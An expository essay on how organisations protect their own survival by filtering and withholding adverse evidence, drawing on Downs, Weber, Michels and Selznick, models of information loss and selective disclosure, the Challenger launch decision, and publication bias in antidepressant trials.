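# Institutional self-preservation: how organisations suppress adverse evidence and expand their mandates

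## Why an organisation's survival can come apart from its purpose

Institutional self-preservation is the tendency of organisations to secure their own existence, funding and standing, sometimes at the expense of the purpose they were set up to serve. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have studied it since the early twentieth century, mostly in government agencies, political parties and trade unions, though the same questions apply to charities, churches and international bodies. It ranges from officials suppressing a report about deaths they might have prevented to an office finishing its task and looking for another. Many organisations do neither, and how common the behaviour is has to be established by evidence.

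An organisation has no wishes of its own, so saying that it "protects itself" is shorthand, either for what its members do or for a pattern in which some organisations last and others disappear. These two meanings lead to different predictions.

### The terms, and the sponsor's problem

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1964) defines an organisation as a system of consciously coordinated activities of two or more people, explicitly created to achieve specific ends. Because an organisation has ends from the outset, we can later ask whether it still serves them.

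A *bureau*, in his usage, is an organisation that meets four further conditions. It is so large that the people at the top personally know fewer than half of the members. Most members work there full time and draw most of their income from it. Superiors hire, promote and keep people based, at least in theory, on how well they do their jobs, not on their birth or periodic election by outside voters. And no outside market sets a value on most of what it produces. The Roman Catholic Church qualified (apart from the Pope, who is elected), and so did the University of California and the Soviet central planning agency. General Motors was large enough but did not qualify, because it could judge its performance by its profits. Two of the conditions matter most for self-preservation. People who live on a salary from an organisation have a stake in its continuing, and without a market, outsiders have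 no profit figure by which to judge it.

An organisation's *sponsor* is whoever funds or authorises it and could in principle close it, such as a legislature, a board, a body of donors or a group of member states. Its *mandate* is the set of tasks and powers that the sponsor has given it or that its officials have come to claim. *Adverse evidence* is information that would count against the organisation if those who fund, oversee or use it knew about it, such as a failed trial or a cheaper rival that does the job as well.

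The sponsor's basic problem is that it relies on the organisation for information about the organisation. Suppose a parliament pays an inspectorate to find dangerous bridges, and the inspectorate's annual report lists three. The country may have only three, or it may have forty and the inspectors passed the rest as sound. Parliament cannot tell which from the number, and the inspectors are the people best placed to tell it.

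Let *v* be the real value of the inspectorate's work in a year and *c* its cost. Parliament wants to keep the inspectorate when *v* is greater than *c*, but it sees only *r*, the value the inspectorate reports. Staff who want their office to continue need *r* to exceed *c*, whatever *v* is. While *v* exceeds *c*, an honest report keeps the office open. When *v* drops below *c*, an honest report would threaten the office, so staff have a reason to overstate its value just when parliament most needs the truth. This sketch leaves out budgets (staff may also want a high *r* in good years, to get more money), but it suggests that a useful organisation's long record of candour is weak evidence of what its officials would do if it stopped being useful.

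Parliament can send in auditors for a second estimate, but they cost money and must get much of their information from the inspectors' own files. An audit office is also one more organisation with a sponsor and a budget. One of Downs's "laws" is that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. His examples were two American oversight bodies, the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office.

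### The classic statements

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, had already described the sponsor's problem in general terms. In *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968), he argued that a political master is always an amateur compared with trained officials, whether that master is a parliament, an elected president or an absolute king. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

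Officials then try to increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber granted that some secrecy has good functional reasons, for instance in diplomacy, military planning or competition between businesses. But he complained that officials defend the "office secret" far beyond those areas, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament and so fight its attempts to conduct its own investigations. He also noticed that when a firm miscalculates, it loses money and may fail, whereas an error in official statistics has no direct economic consequence for the official responsible.

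Weber counted bureaucracy among the social structures that are hardest to destroy, because both officials and the public depend on it. Career officials rely on it for their livelihood and their view of the world, and they share an interest in keeping it going. The public cannot replace trained specialists at short notice, and chaos follows if they stop work. This kind of survival does not depend on loyalty to a particular purpose, since the apparatus will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on in their offices undismayed.

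Weber argued that being indispensable does not in itself make people powerful. Slave economies depended on slaves, he pointed out, yet the slaves had no power. He aimed the remark partly at Robert Michels, a younger German-born sociologist, to whom he had made the same point in a letter of 1906. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels nevertheless argued that a party leader's power comes mainly from being indispensable. The two claims are compatible because a leader, unlike a slave, can threaten to resign.

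Michels based his conclusion, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", on the socialist parties and trade unions of his day, which were committed to equality among members and so should have been the least likely to develop an entrenched leadership. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a representative could not open wage negotiations without written authority signed by every member, and any member could inspect the accounts. Michels thought such arrangements could work only on a very small scale. As membership grows, the business becomes too large and technical for members to supervise, so they hand it to salaried officials and settle for summary reports. The officials acquire skills that nobody else has, and can then win most disputes by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian Chamber resigned after falling out with the rank and file over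 a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

Michels's thesis is about who rules, but he also made an observation that bears on survival. Socialists had come to see the organisation as containing the revolution within itself, so if democracy and organisation clashed, they would sooner give up democracy. The encyclopaedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* describes the resulting leaders as having an interest in the organisation's perpetuation and growth "rather than in its proclaimed ideological aims". Michels called his finding a sociological law, but a collection of examples cannot support so strong a claim, and scholars who have tested it since still disagree about when it holds.

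The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described a more general process in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. An office needs predictable staff, so managers train and reward them for following the rules. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even when this defeats their purpose. For example, a clerk might turn away an eligible widow because she filled in last year's form. Merton called this *goal displacement*. He was writing about rules, but the same can happen with survival. An organisation needs to survive to keep doing good, but it can come to value survival for its own sake.

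The American sociologist Philip Selznick found that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) survived partly by compromising its purpose. Congress chartered the TVA in 1933 as a federal corporation to build power and navigation works in a poor region of the South. According to the retelling in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012), its leaders chose to run its farm programme through local agencies. This won them powerful local and national allies, who helped to prevent the TVA from being dissolved before its electricity business was established. In return, the TVA ended up defending the interests of relatively prosperous farmers and opposing conservation policies that it was originally meant to promote. Whether this was a bad bargain depends on how much one values the electricity, since the TVA might not have survived without the concession.

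Selznick later distinguished a mere organisation, an "expendable tool" for doing a job, from an institution, which people have come to value beyond the technical needs of the task. According to AcaWiki's *Leadership in administration*, a summary of his 1957 book, his test was whether participants would discard the structure once it became less efficient. He did not consider this attachment unhealthy, and he thought a leader's job included protecting the values an institution stands for. But he worried that what keeps an institution running may not serve those values.

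Downs also argued that bureaus change as they age and rarely die; as with politicians, he wrote, "few die and none retire". Over time, officials learn to work more efficiently and write more and more rules, and their goals shift from performing the bureau's functions well to maintaining its structure. The bureau's inertia and scope both grow. Because efficiency improves, he was not describing simple decay. The life cycle is a hypothesis, for which Downs offered no data there, as he was condensing a manuscript of about 180,000 words into a few pages. He did not mean it as an indictment, because he considered much of the behaviour for which people criticise bureaucrats a rational response to their incentives.

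### Three possible causes

If officials hold back bad news or cling to a programme that is no longer useful, the simplest explanation is that they are protecting their jobs and standing. Downs assumed that officials act from self-interest at least part of the time, and two of his types act only from self-interest: *climbers*, who seek power, income and prestige, and *conservers*, who want security and convenience and therefore dislike change. If this explanation is right, officials should resist more when they personally have more to lose. Guaranteeing them equivalent posts elsewhere should reduce their opposition to closure, and climbers should leave a failing organisation as soon as they find something better. These officials should also mostly accept the adverse evidence in private, and hide it because they expect it to convince others.

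Members may instead sincerely identify the mission with the organisation, as Michels's socialists did. Downs's *advocates* judge fairly between proposals within the organisation they are loyal to, but become partisan when it is in conflict with outsiders. Job guarantees should matter much less to such members. Volunteers and retired staff, who have no salary to lose, should fight closure about as hard as employees do. Believers should also be slow to accept adverse evidence, searching an unfavourable study for flaws they would not look for in a favourable one.

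Selection can make most organisations guarded about failure even if none of them is trying to survive. Suppose that agencies happen to be founded with different habits, some candid about failure and some guarded, and that sponsors close the candid ones more often. After some decades most of the survivors will be guarded, although none has become more so. Old organisations will therefore differ from young ones even if no single organisation changes during its life. In Downs's life cycle, by contrast, each bureau changes as it ages. A survey taken at one date cannot distinguish the two accounts, so researchers have to follow the same organisations for years. If bureaus hardly ever die, as Downs believed, selection can have little effect on them, though Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, held that nearly all organisations disappear within a few years.

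The causes can operate together. Weber's official, whose income and outlook both depend on the apparatus, combines the first two. The remedy still depends on which cause dominates. Generous severance pay will not change a believer's mind, and replacing the staff achieves little if the sponsor keeps closing organisations that admit failure. Downs also allowed for *statesmen*, officials who are loyal to society as a whole, although they enjoy power too. An office full of them might well recommend its own abolition, so the first two causes are weaker where such people are more common.

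### What does not count as self-preservation

Suppose the inspectorate that listed three dangerous bridges should have listed forty. If the director took bribes from builders to leave bridges off the list, that is fraud for private gain. The director keeps the money, and the inspectorate is worse off because it could be shut down if the fraud is discovered. If the inspectors relied on a faulty gauge, they made an honest error. Honest errors don't consistently favour the people who make them, so over the years some should make the inspectorate look worse than it is, and staff should publish a correction when they find one. If senior staff knew about the other thirty-seven bridges, realised that their own inspectors had wrongly passed them, and withheld the figure until parliament had voted the budget, that is self-preservation.

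Now suppose a newspaper reports forty dangerous bridges when there are three. Staff who fight back serve the organisation's purpose as well as its survival, because they are defending a useful body against an unfair attack. How staff handle the evidence is usually the best clue to whether they are defending the purpose or only the organisation. People with a good case tend to gain by opening their records, although privacy or a pending lawsuit can prevent them from doing so. The difference is also hard for members to see if they sincerely identify the mission with the organisation, because almost any criticism will feel to them like an unfair attack.

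### From motive to permanence

An organisation that wants to survive depends largely on four mechanisms, which can appear in any order, though each makes the next easier. The first is control of information, because a sponsor who never sees adverse evidence has no reason to act on it. Downs explained why even conscientious chiefs might want this control. They know that orders and reports are distorted as they pass through the ranks, and that much of what their subordinates do cannot be explained by the formal goals, so they fear a thorough outside investigation and go to great lengths to avoid attracting one.

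With its funding safe, the inspectorate can enlarge its mandate. Downs described bureaus as staking out, defending and expanding a "territory" of policy, often for the sensible reason that uncoordinated decisions by neighbouring bureaus disrupt their work. The bridge inspectors start to license builders, and then to train engineers. Builders come to depend on the licences, and local councils plan their repairs around the inspectors' surveys. Alternatives to the inspectorate then disappear as the councils let their own surveyors go, the rival training college shuts, and parliament passes a law that recognises only the inspectorate's certificates. When the truth about the thirty-seven bridges comes out, parliament may have good reason to close the inspectorate but be unable to do so because no one else can inspect the bridges.

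## How bad news is filtered out inside a hierarchy

*Filtering* is the loss or softening of unfavourable information as it passes up a hierarchy. The senior staff of the bridge inspectorate knew about the thirty-seven dangerous bridges when they withheld the figure, but filtering often leaves people at the top of an organisation unaware of bad news, or of how bad it is. It can keep adverse evidence from a sponsor even if nobody at the top lies.

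The first person to learn of a problem is usually someone junior who works close to it. Suppose a field inspector finds a crack in a girder that a colleague passed as sound last year. If she reports it, she makes extra work for herself, embarrasses the colleague and may get a reputation as a nuisance, while the benefit goes to drivers who will never hear of her. So she writes "some deterioration, monitor". Her supervisor has to condense twenty such reports into a page, and he can't restore the detail she left out. The regional director reads that the condition of the bridges is "broadly stable", even though nobody has written anything plainly false.

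Some of this reluctance has nothing to do with careers. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the "MUM effect", the tendency to keep mum about undesirable messages. In their experiment, people learned that a fellow participant should phone home for news, which was either good or bad. They were more willing to let the other person know that the news was good than that it was bad, although they had not caused it and had no boss to fear.

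People have more to lose at work. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. That figure includes anyone who had felt this way even once, and 40 interviews cannot show what share of concerns go unreported. The interviewees mentioned the fear of looking like a complainer, or of spoiling a relationship, at least as often as the fear of punishment. Retaliation against whistleblowers, covered in a later section, therefore explains only part of this silence.

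### How losses build up

Downs argued that, under many common conditions, distortions in officials' reports accumulate as the number of levels rises, so people at the top of a tall hierarchy get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Gordon Tullock, an American economist who had spent nine years in the Foreign Service, called the problem "whispering down the lane". According to Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson's review for Econlib, he thought that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and also increases with the complexity of the message. Tullock's errors are random, which should make some reports too alarming and others too calm, so the excessive optimism Downs described requires most errors to be in the optimistic direction.

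If a warning needs six handovers to reach the top, and each official passes it on with probability 0.9, it arrives with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Six fairly conscientious people would therefore lose almost half of all warnings. With a second, independent chain of the same length, both chains fail with probability 0.47 × 0.47, or about 0.22, so at least one copy arrives with probability of about 0.78.

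The benefit of a second chain depends on the two chains failing independently, and it is much smaller when the people in both think alike. Suppose that in 40% of cases everyone in the organisation has come to see the problem as normal, so neither chain carries the warning. In the other 60%, each chain independently works with probability 0.89. Each chain alone still delivers 53% of warnings, as before, but the two together deliver only 59%.

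The economist Oliver Williamson built a similar loss into a model of the firm in 1967. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) sets out a version in which each manager supervises *s* people and a fraction *a* of the firm's effectiveness survives each link between layers. A firm with *n* layers has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ production workers but produces only (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹ units of output. With seven layers (six links) and *a* = 0.9, it produces 53% of what its workers could, the same figure as for the warning.

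Adding a layer lets the firm employ more workers but makes all of them less productive, so at some point growth stops paying. If *P* is the price of a unit of output, *w* is a production worker's wage and each layer earns *m* times as much as the one below, the most profitable number of layers is roughly

N = 1 + [log(*w*/*P*) + log(*s*/(*s* − *m*)) + log(log *s* / log(*as*))] / log *a*

With *s* = 5, *w*/*P* = 0.3 and *m* = 1.5, the most profitable firm has eight layers and about 78,000 production workers if *a* is 0.9, but only four layers and 125 workers if *a* is 0.8. Modest differences in how well managers communicate can therefore greatly change the limit on a firm's size. Officials in a bureau cannot tell from falling profits that they have passed the limit.

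Williamson assumed the loss without explaining it, and Mookherjee writes that economists have still not fully derived it from people's incentives. Williamson drew on psychology experiments in which people passed a message along a line. Information disappeared even though each person believed they had passed on everything important. Asking managers afterwards whether they had reported the problem would not uncover such a loss, because they would sincerely say yes.

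*Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers passed spoken information through a series of people and sorted it into some 21 types. Distortions could often produce the exact opposite of the intended effect. This supports Tullock's point about noise but provides little evidence on whether people hold back bad news.

The rate of loss also seems to depend on what is being passed along. *Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of controlling staff. Control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, whereas control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The study was about control rather than warnings sent upward, but it counts against using a single value of *a* for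 everything. An engineer's unease may be lost more easily on the way up than a count of units shipped.

### Why an employee may echo the boss

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast gave a reason why employees might distort their findings even if they don't mind delivering bad news. In the basic model, as explained in the blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss pays an employee to estimate some quantity and has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true value, he can judge her work only by comparing the two estimates. Paying her for agreement is sensible up to a point, because if she works harder she will get closer to the truth, and so on average closer to his estimate too. But if she can find out his estimate, the same pay gives her a reason to shift her findings towards it.

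Suppose an inspector surveys a district and finds 10 dangerous bridges, while her boss privately believes there are 4. Her bonus is £1,000 minus £20 times the square of the gap between her report and his estimate. If she has no idea what he thinks, her own finding is her best guess at his estimate, so she reports 10 and gets £280. If she knows he thinks 4, she reports 4 and gets £1,000. If she has only heard a rumour that he thinks 4, and the rumour is as good a guide to his opinion as her survey is, she does best to report the average, 7. The boss will read 7 as a finding, although it gives his own opinion as much weight as her survey.

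The obvious remedy is for the boss to keep quiet until the report is in, but *Why Yes Men* argues that real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men make their views clear. One explanation it offers is that these bosses are judged by their own bosses partly on whether their subordinates agree with them. If that is right, the same incentive operates at every level, and the errors would be biased in the same direction, as Downs's argument requires. The post gives no data on how common such bosses are, and one reader replied that in his workplaces disagreeing with management had been more fashionable.

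Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed in reply that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, leads the employee both to work hard and to report truthfully.

A simple scheme for the bridge case (not theirs) shows how this could be possible. The employer asks the inspector for both the number she found and the number she has heard the boss believes. He then calculates the prediction of 7 himself and pays her according to how close it comes to the boss's estimate. Reporting 10 and 4 now earns her as much as reporting 7 did before, so she loses no money by being honest, and careful work still earns her more because it improves the prediction.

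The scheme depends on several conditions. The employer must know how reliable the survey and the rumour are. The boss must write down his estimate in advance and stick to it, and the inspector must be willing to admit that she has been listening to gossip about him. The employer must be free to set pay by formula, but many public bodies pay by grade. The main reward there is promotion, which a superior may decide on a general impression.

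### The Challenger disaster

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident.

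Engineers had known about the fault in Challenger's booster joint for more than eight years before the accident. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), a pressure test in 1977 showed the two sides of the joint bending apart, when the designers had expected them to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief sent to more senior managers in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

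After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, an inspection showed that hot gas had eroded 0.053 inches of an O-ring it should never have touched. Nobody reported this at the top-level review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall formally accepted that the second O-ring in each joint was not a dependable backup, and flights continued. By October 1985 Thiokol had a team working on a repair, but it was getting so little help that one of its managers, Bob Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!"

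In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Rogers asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had requested this, and Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff then recorded the problem as closed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, testified that closing it was an error and that, as a result, the problem did not come up as an open constraint before Challenger's launch.

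The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986) describes NASA's formal process for moving such information upwards. Contractors (Level IV) certified their own hardware to project managers such as Mulloy (Level III). Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston (Level II), and he reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters (Level I). From July 1985 the joint was under a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until someone resolved the problem. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

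On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature the next morning would be about 26°F. They arranged a teleconference with Marshall and argued that cold would harden the O-rings and make them slower to seal. Roger Boisjoly compared the effect to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy, by his own account, objected that a 53-degree rule might mean waiting until April.

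Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and the company came back on the line to recommend launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Lund testified that he normally had to show Marshall that the booster was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't.

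The recommendation not to launch was weakened further as it went up the hierarchy. At about 11:30 that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. Mulloy told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but said nothing about the O-rings, which he regarded as a Level III issue that his team had resolved. At five in the morning Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that they had settled it. Lucas was outside the chain for launch decisions and told nobody above him. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

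Some of the evidence never entered the discussion. The managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100,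 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011.

Engineers and managers were less clearly divided over the shuttle's main engines. Marshall's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, and the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The estimates may have depended on people's stake in the engine as well as their rank. Feynman suggested that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or might have believed their own figure, which would mean they had hardly been communicating with their engineers.

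### Concealment or habit

The commission leaned towards pressure and concealment as explanations. It was troubled that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally, and it concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book about the launch decision, disagrees with much of this. *Changing NASA*, her chapter in a volume published by NASA (2006), describes a "normalization of deviance" in which nobody had to hide anything. Engineers examined the first damaged O-ring, calculated that the joint could tolerate more damage than that, and accepted it, which made the next case easier to accept. A good flight often followed a bad one, so they thought they had fixed the problem, and eventually damage was so common that it looked like normal performance. O-ring damage also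 did not stand out because every shuttle mission produced anomalies in many parts.

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can conceal a danger. Top administrators relied on the project groups for engineering analysis, and the groups reported that the risk was acceptable. In her account, the groups believed this, and the reviews conveyed it accurately to those above them.

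Feynman had noticed the same reasoning. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which an O-ring failed in tests. He replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, there is no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

The Challenger commission's evidence mostly suggests that managers' private views were no gloomier than their official reports, as they should have been if the managers were hiding the danger. The commission concluded from testimony and letters of the time that Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying, but they also briefed officials there on every earlier case of O-ring damage, which people trying to hide a problem don't usually do.

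But normalisation explains the years of flying with damaged O-rings better than it explains the night before the launch. By then some of the engineers who had lived with the damage were openly objecting, and managers with a customer on the line made the decision without them. Vaughan attributes this to NASA's wider culture, in which schedules, rank and a demand for hard numbers counted for more than an engineer's judgement. She traces that culture to budget decisions in Congress and the White House. That may well be true, but it explains where the pressure came from, so she and the commission are closer on this point than they first appear. Mulloy's call to Aldrich is still hard to square with a simple cover-up, because he seems to have thought that the parachutes were news and the O-rings were not.

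### Second channels and confidential reports

Downs thought top officials needed duplicate sources of information and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though both look inefficient. NASA already had several such channels. A joint team of engineers from Thiokol and Marshall was testing the seals, but it did not report to Level II. Each readiness review covered anomalies from earlier flights, but Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Marshall had also ordered new booster casings to test improved joints, and the order would have alerted Aldrich if the budget had gone through his office. These channels were formally separate, but most of them depended on what the same project office considered serious, much like the two chains that together delivered only 59% of warnings.

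NASA's safety staff should have been another check. *The Silent Safety Program* (1986) records the Rogers Commission's surprise that no witness mentioned them in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

After the disaster, NASA let engineers take part in the whole readiness review, brought astronauts into management and began recording all anomalies so that staff could track them over time. It also set up a safety office at headquarters. But Vaughan reports that this office never got the direct authority the commission had recommended, and that the safety offices at the individual centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers tried to get satellite pictures of the damage, but managers blocked the attempts because the engineers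 had not followed the proper procedure. Safety staff were at the management meetings this time but raised no challenge. Columbia broke up on its return, killing another seven people.

The people who checked the shuttle's flight software seem to have done much better than other groups at NASA. Feynman found no sign of slipping standards among them. An independent team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious enough to trace to its origin. These testers had an advantage over the safety staff because they could produce their own evidence without relying on the developers to report problems. Software tests are also far cheaper than rocket tests, although managers had still suggested cutting back the software tests.

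Tullock suggested that supervisors check their subordinates' work at random and without notice, which has a similar advantage. A regional director who visits five bridges herself does not need to rely on a report that calls them "stable".

Confidential reporting makes speaking up less risky. NASA has run such a scheme for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise them. NASA staff remove the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them promptly. The scheme has received well over a million reports, which suggests that many people will describe their own mistakes when it is safe to do so. That figure does not measure how many incidents still go unreported or how many accidents the scheme has prevented, and reports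 could rise because flying has become more dangerous or because people have become more willing to report.

A confidential channel also works only if someone is worried enough to use it. Before the Challenger accident, engineers had written a series of memos expressing concern about the O-rings. Vaughan found no such memos about foam in the years before the Columbia accident, because NASA had treated foam damage as a maintenance matter since the first shuttle flight.

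## Why organisations publish good results and hold back bad ones

When bad news reaches an organisation's leaders, they have to decide whether to tell anyone outside. Often they practise *selective disclosure*, publishing the favourable findings and withholding the unfavourable ones without stating anything false. According to a well-known argument in economics, this should hardly ever work, because outsiders ought to realise that bad results are being withheld.

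### The unravelling argument

Suppose outside engineers grade the bridge inspectorate from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely beforehand, and give a certificate stating the grade only to the director. She can show it to parliament or withhold it, but she can't forge one. Parliament knows she has it and sets her budget in proportion to the grade it expects.

If directors always kept quiet, parliament would expect the average grade, which is 3. A director with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing her certificate. Once parliament realises this, it concludes that a silent director must have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Now a director with a 3 gains by showing hers. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a director with a 2 shows hers too. Parliament then treats silence as a 1, and only a director with the worst grade has nothing to gain from disclosure.

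The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this "unravelling" result in 1981. It appeals to policymakers because it implies that if evidence is easy to check and publish, all but the worst organisations will disclose it without being forced to.

In practice, many organisations do not publish their bad results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that many restaurants posted their hygiene grades only when the law required it, and that many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

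One possible reason is that disclosure has a cost, for example because it helps competitors. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. Suppose findings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing one costs *c*. If firms hide everything below a threshold *t*, outsiders value a silent firm at *t*/2, the average of what is hidden. A firm exactly at the threshold gets *t* − *c* from publishing and *t*/2 from silence, which are equal when *t* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 is enough to keep the worst 20% of findings hidden, even if everyone knows they exist and interprets silence correctly.

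### When outsiders don't know whether there is any evidence

Another accounting theorist, Ronald Dye, found in 1985 that concealment can survive even when publishing costs nothing. In the inspectorate example, parliament knew about the certificate. If parliament couldn't be sure the engineers had come, a silent director could be hiding a bad grade or could have no grade at all, and she couldn't prove that she had none.

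Suppose again that findings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a firm has one with probability *p*. Let *v* be the value that outsiders put on a silent firm. A firm with a finding publishes it only if it is above *v*. The silent firms are then a mixture. A fraction 1 − *p* of all firms have no finding, and are worth ½ on average. Another fraction, *pv*, are hiding a finding somewhere between 0 and *v*, and are worth *v*/2 on average. If outsiders judge silence correctly, *v* must equal the average over the mixture:

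*v* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pv* × *v*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pv*]

Multiplying out gives *pv*² + 2(1 − *p*)*v* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*v* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

Firms hide everything below 0.41 when *p* = 0.5, below 0.24 when *p* = 0.9, and below 0.09 when *p* = 0.99. At *p* = 1 the threshold is zero and the unravelling argument applies in full.

So organisations conceal less as outsiders become surer that evidence exists, even before those outsiders have seen any of it. But the decline is slow, and a sponsor who is 99% sure that a finding exists will still not see the worst 9% of findings, which are the ones it most needs.

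Outsiders in this model value silent firms correctly on average, at *v*, but they are badly wrong about some of them. At *p* = 0.5, they value a silent firm with a finding of 0.05 at 0.41. Part of that firm's gain comes from firms that really have no evidence, which outsiders mark down from 0.5 to 0.41.

Parliament could use this result by requiring the inspectorate to announce every survey before it begins. Inspectors could still withhold the findings, but everyone would know that findings existed. The inspectorate could get round such a rule by doing fewer surveys. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 model by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in which sellers avoid testing their products because customers would later demand the results. An organisation therefore partly chooses the probability *p*, and a rule that punishes only concealment can discourage it from gathering evidence.

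### How people read silence

Both models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. To test this, Jin and colleagues had people play a game much like the one with the director's certificate. A sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

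Senders almost always revealed the highest numbers, in line with the theory, but some withheld middling ones. This worked because receivers who saw no number guessed too high. Senders were shrewd about hiding bad numbers and, on average, correctly predicted how receivers would behave, yet the same sort of people were too trusting as receivers.

The unravelling can stop even if only some receivers are naive. Suppose half of the receivers ignore the meaning of silence and guess 3, the average of all five numbers, while the other half realise that only 1s and 2s are being hidden and guess 1.5. The average guess is 2.25, so a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. Such a split is plausible, since Jin and colleagues estimated that most receivers were close to either fully naive or not naive at all.

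Receivers improved when they learned the true number immediately after every round, and senders eventually disclosed all but the worst numbers. When players stayed in one role throughout and got slower or vaguer feedback, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. A legislature is in a similar position, because it is always the receiver and may learn years later, or never, what an agency left out of an annual report. But members of parliament have more at stake than players in a laboratory, and they can employ people to question what agencies tell them.

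### Antidepressant trials

To measure suppression, researchers must compare published findings with a complete list of findings, which organisations that hide results rarely supply. Drug approval in the United States is an exception, because a company that wants to sell a new drug must report all of its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not they went well. The FDA later publishes its reviews, but most doctors learn about drugs from journals.

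In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and several colleagues compared the FDA's assessments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive in the journals. Of the 36 trials the FDA did not judge positive, 22 never reached a journal, and most of the rest appeared in articles that gave a favourable impression, for instance by leading with a result that did not address the trial's main question.

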